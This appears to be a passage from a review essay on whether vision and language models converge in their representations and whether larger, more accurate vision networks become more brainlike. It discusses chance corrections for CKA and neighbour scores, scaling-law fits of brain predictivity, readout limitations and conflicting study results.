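The problem is worst for global measures, which compare the similarities between all pairs of images, not just close neighbours. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, researchers make a table of how similarly it represents each pair of images. CKA is essentially the correlation between two networks' tables.

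Width, the number of units in a layer, inflates CKA. Suppose two networks, each with *d* units in the layer being compared, respond independently to *n* images. Some of their units will still vary together by chance because the number of images is limited. CKA sums squared covariances, so positive and negative coincidences do not cancel, and their expected total grows with the number of pairs of units. After normalisation, the score expected by chance is of order *d*/*n*. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 1,024 photographs and captions, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance alone raised the widest networks' scores considerably.

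Width has no such effect on the neighbour score. If two networks' neighbour sets are unrelated, they share on average a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of their *k* neighbours, where *n* is the number of images. With ten neighbours and 1,024 images, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 is low compared with the maximum of 1, but it is about sixteen times the score expected by chance for a single pair of layers.

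Having more layers inflates both kinds of score. Researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair of layers across the two networks and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144. If chance scores have spread σ, the expected maximum over *M* pairs of layers can exceed their average by an amount of order σ√(log *M*).

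Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance level directly. They shuffle the images of one network, so that its representation of a husky might face the other network's representation of a mug, and compute the score again. Many shuffles show how high the score gets when no real correspondence exists. They take a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time and rescale the original score *s*:

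corrected score = max( 0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ) )

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, and one of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. The correction for depth applies each shuffle to all layers of a network at once and again takes the best match over all pairs of layers. The threshold therefore also comes from best matches, so a deeper network gains no advantage from its extra comparisons.

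The study tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. After correction, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Other global measures behaved similarly, but the neighbour score kept its correlation of about 0.85. A further test of distances among close neighbours found no agreement after correction, so the models agreed only on which items were neighbours. Two models might both place a husky next to a malamute, for example, but disagree about how close the two are or whether dogs are nearer to cats than to cars.

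Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a refinement of the original. Huh and colleagues had already based their claim on neighbours, because their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a reasonable defence of the measure, but a shared model of the whole world would have to include those similarities.

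### What exactly the models share

Two later studies question whether "local but not global" is the right description. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways at once. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which images are related, while CKA is global and also uses numerical similarities.

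To separate the two differences, they used a global measure that ignores distances: the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the images into one network. Two models agree on this measure if their trees link the same pairs of images. After the correction for width and depth, this agreement also tended to grow with model size, and across the 204 pairs it correlated at 0.97 with the neighbour score.

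They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp( −|log(*d*₁/*d*₂)| / τ )

In this formula, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical large distance, and τ now sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates. With τ at 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 20% keeps 16% of its weight. At that setting, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. With τ at 0.01, both fell to about 6%. The scores also grew less with model size as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, near and far, but much less on how far apart they are.

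In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this. A minimum spanning tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats a local measure, which explains why the two scores correlate closely.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that global convergence remains an open question, although the correction had seemed to settle it. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and correcting the best match over all layers subtracts roughly the highest of these levels. In some families of language models, this highest level grows with model size at least as fast as the raw score does. For the LLaMA models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three model sizes. When Shi and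 colleagues chose the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families.

Their other results also make the neighbour score look less reliable. When they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept the number of neighbours at ten, the typical score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the original, so the test depends on finer distinctions. The chance level fell even faster, so the score rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. A score such as 0.16 therefore means little without the number of images and neighbours used.

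The results also depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activity values before comparing networks. With clipping, agreement between the BLOOMZ family of language models and vision models rose with model size at the middle layers, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours. Without it, agreement fell with size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend has remained after the correction for size in several studies, but these studies largely share one set of models, captions and processing steps. They also compare vision models with language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about the original finding on 78 vision models.

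### Convergence on humans is a separate claim

Even perfect agreement among models would not show that they are becoming more like people. Suppose two networks share five of ten neighbours with each other, and each shares four with a person. After more training, they might share eight with each other but only three with the person. This could happen if both learned the same background cues from similar photographs. The decline that Serre's laboratory reports is therefore compatible with convergence among models.

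Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, as additional support, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) also notes. They argue that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images, sounds and words, and that evolution adapted human vision to tasks on which engineers also train networks. Under the rival Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, a system's representations should instead reflect its own senses and needs. Huh and colleagues report no new brain recordings, but in one small study they compared representations of colour with human perception. They derived some representations from how often colours occur near each other in images, and others from language models. In both cases, the distances between colours roughly matched the differences people perceive.

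Models can also converge on humanlike representations only if people's own representations are alike. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Eight people had viewed thousands of photographs, most of them different for each person. The researchers learned a separate representation for each person, then looked for a rotation that would map one person's representation onto another's. To find it, they used only the overall arrangement of points in each representation and no photographs that both people had seen. They then tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. One person's translated response identified the correct photograph in another's data 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.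 People's visual responses evidently share much of their geometry, but this result doesn't show whether networks are approaching it.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* compares the same networks with each other and with the brain, using linear readouts to predict one network's activity from another's and fMRI responses from each network. Accuracy, similarity between networks and brain match rise together, which the paper links to local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which representations vary near an image. This dimension was lower in networks that were more accurate, more like the best network and more brainlike, and it fell as networks and training sets grew.

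Most of the analysis concerns one family of convolutional networks, ConvNeXt, and a brain region that responds to bodies. When the researchers added other architectures, the correlations weakened but remained significant. Networks still resembled members of their own family much more than networks from other families. Among the ConvNeXts, five networks trained on about 22,000 image categories appear to match the brain best, ahead of versions of the same networks trained further on the standard 1,000. This suggests that ImageNet accuracy is not what matters most.

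### Dimensions that recur across models

Another approach is to identify the parts of a representation that recur in many networks and test whether those parts are the brainlike ones. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) is an early example. According to *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, it found that structure shared by many networks matches responses in human visual cortex more closely than structure specific to one network.

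The later study extended this to 162 vision models. For each model, the researchers computed how similar its representations of the object images were to one another, and broke the resulting table of similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every image a weight of zero or more, so one dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things. The researchers paired each dimension with its counterpart in every other model and averaged the agreement, after subtracting the agreement that shuffled images would give. This score, which they call universality, ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84.

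Volunteers then looked at the highest-weighted images for each of about a thousand dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions grouped images by a concept, such as animals or food, and sometimes also by appearance.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of macaque IT neurons (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). Within models, the more universal half of the dimensions gave an odd-one-out accuracy of 42%, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Training models further on human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine cases.

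This is good evidence that what models have in common is also what they share with primates. But universality had no relation to ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.04 across 101 models) or to the number of parameters (0.08). Dimensions peculiar to one model also contributed just as much to its similarities as the shared ones did. Of the 162 models, 25 were trained on single narrow tasks, such as removing noise from images, and scored low on universality. If they also predict IT poorly, they account for part of the correlation between universality and IT prediction.

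The ConvNeXt study and the study of 162 models both found that networks which resemble other networks tend to resemble brains, but they differ on whether those networks are also more accurate. This may be because of their samples, since the more accurate ConvNeXt networks are mostly larger or trained on more images, while the 162 models vary in architecture, objective and data at once. The studies also define similarity between models differently, one by linear prediction and the other by recurring dimensions.

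### Changing one factor at a time

Comparing ready-made networks cannot show which of their differences makes them brainlike, so Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained their own for *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, varying model size, training length and the type of image. They then compared these networks with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four. MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and shows the timing of that activity more precisely than fMRI.

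Training had the largest effect. In a network with 7 billion parameters, the average correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after training, when it reached 0.45 at the best location. These averages cover many regions outside the visual pathway, so they cannot be compared with the IT scores from macaques. Half of the gain came within the first 2% of training. The match developed first with early visual areas and took much longer with the prefrontal cortex.

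Raugel and colleagues also trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more brainlike with training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best in almost every region. General visual structure can therefore produce some resemblance to the brain, and training on the kinds of things people see produces more. This fits poorly with the strongest version of the Platonic idea, in which any rich source of data leads to the same representations, although satellite and cell images may be too narrow a sample of the world to test it.

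Larger networks also matched the brain better:

| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Average fMRI correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The differences are statistically reliable but small. Each network has about four times as many parameters as the one before, and the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002, which would also be expected if brain predictivity levels off with scale. The table leaves out the version with 7 billion parameters. That version scored 0.09, lower than the smallest network here, but it trained for longer and the figures may not be comparable.

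Increasing model size helped mostly in higher-level regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and little in V1 and V2. Serre's laboratory found its decline in macaque IT among ImageNet-trained networks, whereas Raugel and colleagues varied the size and training of a single model family, not its ImageNet accuracy. They showed that scale can make a network more brainlike, but not that higher ImageNet accuracy does.

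## The case that brain predictivity levels off while behaviour keeps improving

In the DINOv3 comparison by Raugel and colleagues, each larger network matched the brain slightly better than the one before, but the improvement shrank each time. If the gains keep shrinking, brain predictivity will level off well short of a perfect score without ever falling. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf of EPFL hold roughly this view. They call this levelling off saturation, meaning that more training compute, data or parameters bring almost no further gain. They also found that behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates as they scaled up their networks, as measured by which objects the networks confused with each other.

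### Training 600 networks under controlled conditions

For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained their own networks from scratch, as Raugel and colleagues did. The more than 600 networks included AlexNet, several families of convolutional networks, vision transformers and CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections inspired by the brain. To vary size without changing the design, they built 22 versions of one small ResNet with layers between a sixteenth and four times the original width, and 11 more with different numbers of layers.

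They varied the training data separately. Some networks learned from all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. Others learned from only 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category. The training sets ranged from 565 images to well over a million.

The researchers then ran five Brain-Score tests on each network. The V4 and IT tests use the macaque recordings from the 2018 Brain-Score paper, which Schrimpf also led. The V1 and V2 tests use the responses of 205 macaque neurons to 315 images of textures. In each case the researchers fitted a linear readout on 90% of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

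The behavioural test covers 240 images. A simple classifier, trained on 2,160 labelled images, turns the network's activity into a choice between objects. The score is the correlation between the network's pattern of confusions and that of primates. For example, if people often mistake one picture of a dog for a bear, a network scores higher if its classifier also leans towards "bear" for that picture. The researchers divided all five scores by the highest value possible on each test.

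The researchers used the same recordings to choose a layer for each brain area and to score it, which can inflate the score. To check for this, they tested a varied subset of the networks on Brain-Score's private data. The private and public scores agreed almost perfectly, so reusing the recordings is unlikely to have produced the trends.

### The two curves

Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the results with curves of a kind that machine-learning researchers use to predict how performance grows with scale. With *C* for the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, in units of 10¹³, the fitted curves are

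brain predictivity = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)

behavioural agreement = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

The first number in each formula is the limit that the score approaches as *C* grows, and the second term is how far the score is below that limit. Multiplying *C* by 100 cuts this gap by about half for brain predictivity and about a quarter for behaviour.

Increasing *C* from 10⁶ to 10⁸ raises brain predictivity from about 0.42 to 0.45, and behavioural agreement from about 0.39 to 0.54. If the curves hold, another hundredfold increase would add less than 0.02 to brain predictivity but about 0.11 to behavioural agreement. Brain predictivity is therefore already close to its limit, which is less than half of the maximum score.

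A curve of this form can rise or level off but cannot turn downwards, so the fit alone could not have revealed a decline like the one Serre's laboratory reports. A steep decline would still have left the largest networks well below the curve.

The same pattern appeared with other kinds of training. In networks trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, behavioural agreement rose while brain predictivity levelled off. The researchers also tested 94 ready-made networks, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2 trained on much larger and more varied collections. Extensive training brought these networks closer to primate behaviour but did not raise their brain predictivity much above the plateau. Further training on images altered to fool the network improved the scores of some ResNets, but those scores stayed on the curves fitted to the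 other networks.

### How far to trust the behavioural limit

The behavioural limit of 1 is an extrapolation, as no network had come close to a perfect score. The fitting method allows any limit up to 1, and scores that have not begun to flatten push the estimate towards that bound, so the figure reflects the lack of a plateau so far. On the published curve, a score of 0.9 would require a *C* of about 10¹⁹, which is 10¹¹ times the upper value in the example above. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes and datasets they tested.

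The design of the test gives another reason for doubt. Behavioural agreement rose closely with accuracy, as expected while networks still make many errors that people avoid. But once a network recognises the objects better than people do, it can score higher only by making the same mistakes they do, and training for accuracy does not reward that. The 2018 Brain-Score comparison had already found lower behavioural scores among its most accurate networks.

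The test is also narrow, covering only which objects get confused in 240 images. Results on a different task were less favourable. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) trained small sequence-processing networks on top of fixed vision models of increasing size, then compared their behaviour with people's. Agreement fell slightly across three increasing sizes of EVA02-CLIP, from 0.438 to 0.415 to 0.405, and showed no consistent gain across ConvNeXt models of 28 million to 348 million parameters. Accuracy on the task did not rise consistently with size either, so the experiment reveals little about what happens when accuracy improves, but it is evidence against assuming that larger vision models will generally behave more like people.

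### Why behaviour and brain activity might separate

Gokce and Schrimpf document the split but do not establish its cause. One plausible reason is that the two tests require different things. The behavioural classifier learns from object labels, so anything that makes categories easier to tell apart can help it. The readout for a recording site has to predict that site's response to every image, including differences between two pictures of the same car. Training a network to name objects does little to make it preserve all of those differences in the form that IT neurons do. The 2014 control by Yamins and colleagues indicated that part of the IT signal reflects something other than an object's category.

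Two systems can also make the same choices using different internal activity. Conversely, some untrained networks predicted brain responses to a degree because of their architecture alone, while their behavioural agreement was almost zero. A fitted readout can find useful patterns in the output of random filters, particularly for early visual areas, but those patterns help little in identifying objects.

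Gains from training increased along the visual pathway, from V1 through V2, V4 and IT to behaviour. The limit of 0.48 is for the brain areas combined. V1 and V2 respond least to scale, so including them makes the combined curve flatter than a curve for IT alone.

### Data, parameters and architecture

Adding training images raised brain predictivity more than adding parameters did. When Gokce and Schrimpf enlarged networks trained on the full datasets, the fitted limit on brain predictivity was 0.44. When they enlarged the training set instead, the limit was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. Within a family, larger networks also needed many more images to reach a given score.

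To find the best way of dividing a training budget, the researchers fitted a formula that includes both factors:

shortfall = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here the shortfall is 1 minus the score, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. *E* is the shortfall that would remain with unlimited parameters and images, and the other two terms are the shortfall from having too few of each. The fit implies that the number of images should grow as *C*^0.7 and the number of parameters as *C*^0.3. With 100 times the compute, it would be best to use about 25 times the images and four times the parameters.

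Most of the networks made 100 passes through their training images, so networks with more images also trained for more steps. The advantage of data over parameters may therefore come partly from longer training.

The kind of training image also affected brain predictivity. A ResNet trained on a version of ImageNet with over 10,000 categories scored about as well as the curves from the smaller datasets predicted. Training on photographs of places gave lower scores than predicted, and training on 1.2 million images of handwritten digits hardly changed brain predictivity. This agrees with what Raugel and colleagues found for satellite and microscope images.

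Architecture made a large difference only when data were scarce. ResNets and EfficientNets, which are both convolutional, had fairly high brain predictivity before any training, and CORnet-S did well after little training. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more images before their scores began to rise. With enough data, all of these families reached similar scores, so building in some of the brain's structure reduced the training needed but did not raise the plateau.

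### The plateau in eight brain datasets

The 2025 study relied on a few sets of macaque recordings, two of them with only a few hundred texture images, so its plateau might have been specific to those data. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested the same collection of networks on eight datasets. Three came from electrodes in macaques, two from human fMRI, and the others from MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp.

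In all eight, brain predictivity rose with training compute and then levelled off. The curves the researchers fitted to their own networks also predicted the results for twelve larger ready-made networks, some of them trained on about two billion images. Measures based on similarities between images, instead of predictions for individual sites, showed the same general pattern, although the trend was weaker without a fitted readout.

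DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached comparable levels despite large differences in size and training data. In a separate comparison of nine networks, the average score changed little between AlexNet and much more recent systems. Five of the nine appear below, including Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and language. All scores are correlations corrected for noise.

| Network | Macaque V1 and V2 | Macaque V4 and IT | Human fMRI | Human MEG | Average of all eight |
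|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.482 | 0.719 | 0.400 | 0.373 | 0.501 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.416 | 0.725 | 0.451 | 0.421 | 0.523 |
| ConvNeXt trained with CLIP | 0.442 | 0.720 | 0.480 | 0.441 | 0.531 |
| DINOv3 (base) | 0.445 | 0.713 | 0.492 | 0.450 | 0.537 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.435 | 0.725 | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.542 |

The trend differs between the datasets in the average. The older macaque data show little sign of improvement since AlexNet. These five networks are almost tied on the V4 and IT recordings that Brain-Score has used since 2018, and AlexNet is the best of them on the V1 and V2 recordings. But the human fMRI and MEG data in the table show moderate gains, with the newest network scoring about 0.09 higher than AlexNet.

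Brain predictivity also kept rising with accuracy for longer than the word "plateau" suggests. Gokce and colleagues correlated accuracy with brain predictivity in 84 brain regions and sensor groups, separately for networks trained on ImageNet and on EcoSet. All 168 correlations were positive. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and average brain predictivity was still 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.72 for EcoSet. However, 40% is far below the 70% accuracy at which Linsley and colleagues place the peak in IT predictivity, so these correlations do not isolate the range in which the two groups disagree.

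### How much of the plateau comes from the readout

In the same study, the largest and most reliable gains came from neither the networks nor their training. They came from using more brain data to fit the readout. Gokce and colleagues kept the networks fixed and varied *F*, the number of images with recorded responses available for the fit. For the largest set of macaque recordings, with 22,248 photographs, the result was

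brain predictivity = 0.92 − 0.81 × (*F*/10)^(−0.25)

This formula gives a brain predictivity of 0.66 with 1,000 fitting images, 0.78 with 10,000 and 0.80 with the full set. On the same recordings, using the full set, AlexNet scored 0.753 and the best of the nine networks scored 0.804. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 fitting images therefore raises the score by more than twice as much as replacing AlexNet with the best network.

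Fitting a readout on more images raises the score even though the network has not changed, because the readout has many weights to estimate from few, noisy examples. In this study, a linear readout had 230 million weights on average, and in the large macaque dataset the animals saw each image used for fitting only once. With so little data, the readout fails to capture some of the real relationships between network and brain, and it captures more of them as images are added.

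This makes it harder to interpret the plateau as a limit of the models. A score of 0.80 could mean that the network lacks a fifth of what a perfect score requires, or that it has nearly everything but the readout cannot extract it from the available data. If the formula for the large macaque dataset holds, unlimited fitting images would raise the score from 0.80 to 0.92, so more than half of the shortfall comes from the readout. For the larger of the two fMRI datasets, the score would rise only from 0.69 to about 0.78, leaving a gap of about 0.22 that more data of the same kind would not close, at least with a linear readout.

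In the other four datasets tested this way, the fitted limit was a perfect score of 1, but this has the same weakness as the behavioural limit. For one EEG dataset, the actual score was about 0.25 and the exponent was 0.05, so reaching 0.9 along that curve would take more than 10¹⁹ images. Such a fit shows only that the score was still rising at the largest number of images tested.

Limited fitting data can also hide differences between networks. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) gives a way to see this. It divides a network's activity into independent patterns, ordered by how strongly they vary across images, and writes the error of a readout fitted on *p* images as

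error(*p*) = Σ *Wᵢ* × *Eᵢ*(*p*)

*Wᵢ* is the share of the brain's response that pattern *i* could account for, and *Eᵢ*(*p*) is the part of that share that the readout still gets wrong after *p* images. *Eᵢ*(*p*) depends on how strongly the network's patterns vary, because a readout needs more images to learn weak patterns than strong ones. One network might carry most of its brain-related information in its strongest patterns, while another carries more in total but partly in weak patterns. The two could predict the brain equally well with a few thousand images, and the second could predict it better with a hundred thousand.

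Scaling up a network might therefore add brain-related information that current datasets are too small to reveal. It is equally possible that more fitting images would improve all the networks' predictions by the same amount, so the plateau would remain but at a higher level. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the training curves with several amounts of fitting data and checking whether the larger networks improve more than the smaller ones.

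The form of the readout also affects the score. Gokce and colleagues tried a readout that first uses attention to select information from different parts of the image, and they shared that step across the people or monkeys in a dataset. It had less than a tenth as many weights as the linear readout, yet it raised the score on the large macaque dataset from 0.801 to 0.846 and on the larger fMRI dataset from 0.693 to 0.724. It did worse on MEG and on one of the EEG datasets. The linear mapping therefore caused part of the apparent limit in the macaque and fMRI data, although the usual objection to flexible readouts applies here. Training the networks on brain recordings also raised scores slightly.

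Independent evidence also suggests that linear scores distinguish poorly between good networks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. It counted a model as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the uncertainty range of the best model's score, estimated by resampling the ten people. In most visual regions, several models tied, even though they had learned tasks as different as predicting missing parts of videos, matching images to captions and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

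The researchers then applied a stricter test, mainly using a measure based on similarities between the videos. Each brain region resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, and this pattern is consistent across people. A model layer that corresponds to a region should show the same pattern. Models that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply on this test, and even top-ranked ones often failed it. Networks on the same plateau may therefore differ from one another, and from the brain, in ways that brain predictivity does not measure.

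## Why brain studies find decline, plateau or growth

The studies that report decline, plateau and growth used different networks, recordings and ways of fitting trends, so some of their disagreement may come from the methods rather than the networks. For example, the decline that Linsley and colleagues found in their 2023 recordings depended on only 14 photographs per monkey.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used many more images and found that similarity declined as accuracy rose. They used the macaque recordings behind Brain-Score's V4 and IT tests, with 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories. They measured whether the same pictures are easy or hard to classify from a network's activity as from a monkey's neurons, rather than how well the network predicts each neuron.

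For a pair of categories such as cars and planes, they found the weighted sum of a network's units that best separates the two, and did the same with the neurons. This gives each picture a number for each observer: an obvious car is far from the dividing line, and an ambiguous one is close to it. They correlated the two observers' numbers within each category and averaged the results over all pairs of categories. To correct for noise, they split the neurons and units into halves and computed

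corrected correlation = *r*(between observers) / *r*(within observers)

The corrected correlation is the average correlation between half of one observer's data and half of the other's, divided by the average correlation between two halves of the same observer's data. If these averages are 0.24 and 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.40.

Agreement between the two monkeys was 0.57. The 43 networks trained on standard ImageNet averaged only 0.29 agreement with the monkeys, and the more accurate networks had lower agreement (a correlation of −0.70). Thirteen networks trained on larger or more varied datasets averaged 0.24.

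### The studies side by side

| Study | Networks | Recordings | Horizontal axis | Trend fitted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | 135 ready-made | 14 photographs per macaque, shown at many positions; mostly face-selective IT | ImageNet accuracy | Best networks | Decline |
| Qian and colleagues | 43 ready-made | 3,200 object images, two macaques; V4 and IT combined | ImageNet accuracy | All networks | Decline |
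| Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025 | Over 600 trained for the study | Brain-Score macaque data; V1, V2, V4 and IT | Training compute | All networks | Plateau |
| Gokce and colleagues, 2026 | The same collection, plus larger ready-made ones | Eight macaque and human datasets, the largest with 22,248 photographs | Compute, and separately accuracy | All networks | Plateau with compute; positive correlation with accuracy |
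| Raugel and colleagues, 2025 | DINOv3 versions trained for the study | Human fMRI and MEG, many regions | Size and training length | All networks | Growth, with shrinking gains from size |
| *Local Intrinsic Dimension*, 2026 | Ready-made, mostly ConvNeXt | Human fMRI, mainly a body-responsive region | ImageNet accuracy | All networks | Growth |

Differences in recordings cannot explain all of the disagreement, because results also differ among studies that used Brain-Score's macaque data. Linsley and colleagues found a decline, Qian and colleagues found a decline on another measure, and Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau.

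The choice of networks and horizontal axis probably matters more. When researchers train their own networks, they can vary size or compute and keep the rest of the training fixed. Ready-made networks with different accuracies also differ in architecture, image size and training method. Suppose an older family of networks rises from 70% to 76% accuracy as its members get larger, while its IT score rises from 0.50 to 0.52. A newer family rises from 80% to 85% as its members get larger, while its IT score rises from 0.46 to 0.48. Both families become more brainlike with size, but a line fitted to IT score against accuracy for all the networks slopes downwards.

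This could explain the growth within DINOv3 and ConvNeXt and the decline across mixed collections. It would also mean that the 43 networks in the study by Qian and colleagues provide weaker evidence than 43 independent networks would, because members of a family strongly resembled one another. But Gokce and Schrimpf found that different families reached similar scores once they had enough training data, which makes large differences between families less likely.

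The type of trend a study fits also affects its result, because a Pareto front must slope downwards and the scaling curves cannot turn downwards. Qian and colleagues avoided both constraints by correlating the scores of all their networks with accuracy.

### Which way each artefact pushes

Researchers usually score only the layer that best matches a brain area, which *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* describes as standard practice. This favours deeper networks, as it does when networks are compared with each other, so it could hide a decline but not cause one.

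Scoring only one layer can also put deep networks at a disadvantage. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* found that units from several layers, often two or three, approximated V4 neurons better than units from a single layer. If newer networks use several layers to do what AlexNet does in one, a single-layer score will underrate them. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) found a clearer correspondence between layers and the order of brain areas in AlexNet than in a ResNet or a vision transformer. Single-layer scoring may therefore suit older networks better, which could produce a plateau or a mild decline.

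Qian and colleagues used only the last layer before the category scores. As accuracy rises, that layer may become more specialised for ImageNet's 1,000 categories while an earlier layer still matches IT as well as before. The decline they found may therefore not extend to the layer that matches IT best.

The work on chance levels for network comparisons showed that wide layers inflate some similarity scores, which again favours large networks. But when a readout is tested on new images, extra weights can make it fit noise and predict worse. The 2023 recordings provide 3,584 responses per neuron in one monkey and 686 in the other, but positions within the same photograph share its objects and background. If a readout needs more varied data to extract brain-related information from accurate networks, such recordings could make those networks seem less brainlike than they are.

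The 2023 recordings include face-selective sites, which could also push the trend downwards because ImageNet has no face category. These sites cannot explain the declines in the Brain-Score data.

ImageNet's labelling quirks affect measured accuracy, the graph's horizontal axis. A network that learns which of two acceptable labels ImageNet uses gains accuracy without getting better at recognising objects. Such gains stretch the accurate end of the graph and flatten the trend, but they turn it downwards only if learning the quirks also worsens the match with the brain. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal with relabelled images, so the quirks are unlikely to be the main cause.

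The choice of test images can make real progress look like a plateau. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* compared how well AlexNet and a vision transformer predicted human brain scans. On images similar to those used to fit the readout, AlexNet did better in lower visual areas and the transformer did better in higher ones, by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On synthetic images unlike those used in the fit, the transformer did better in both lower and higher areas, by up to 25 points. Two networks cannot establish a trend, but this result shows that the usual test, on images similar to those used in the fit, can understate one model's advantage over another.

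### How too few images could create a false decline

In the theory set out in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, a readout needs more images to learn a network's weak activity patterns than its strong ones. Apart from a factor common to all patterns, the share of a pattern's brain signal that the readout still misses after *p* images is

*Eᵢ*(*p*) ∝ ( *κ* / (*pλᵢ* + *κ*) )²

Here *λᵢ* is the strength of pattern *i*, meaning how much it varies across images. The threshold *κ* depends on the readout's settings, the number of images and the strengths of all the patterns. If *pλᵢ* is nine times *κ* for a strong pattern, the readout misses only 1% of that pattern's signal. For a pattern one hundredth as strong, it misses 84%. With ten times as many images and the same *κ*, it would miss 28% of the weak pattern's signal. In practice *κ* also falls as images are added, so the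 improvement would be larger.

Accurate networks could therefore score too low on a small dataset if they hold more of their brain-related information in weak patterns. Qian and colleagues' method could have a similar effect, because they reduced all the networks to the same number of dimensions before comparing them, which tends to discard weak patterns.

Across 516 layers from 32 networks, the theory's predicted errors closely matched the measured ones for V4 and IT (an *R*² of 0.97 for both). Some layers had large errors in a few patterns, while others with similar overall error had small errors in many.

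They then examined why training improves the prediction of IT. They combined the pattern strengths of a trained ResNet-50 with the alignment of an untrained copy, and vice versa. Alignment here means how the brain's responses are distributed across the network's patterns. Most of the benefit came from the trained network's better alignment. The number of dimensions a network effectively uses predicted its brain fit poorly.

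A wider or higher-dimensional network therefore does not necessarily score lower. Under the theory, using too few images could create a false decline, but no one has shown that the most accurate networks store their brain-related information in weaker patterns.

### What a regression score can establish

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 models in controlled groups. Architecture and training objective made little difference to how well the models matched human visual cortex. According to Qian and colleagues' summary, moving from standard ImageNet to the version with about 21,000 categories did not significantly improve the match, but training on objects gave a much better match than training on places or faces alone.

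These results fit a plateau, because engineers have mostly improved networks by changing things that have little effect on brain scores. But the scores could also be similar because they aren't sensitive enough to distinguish the networks.

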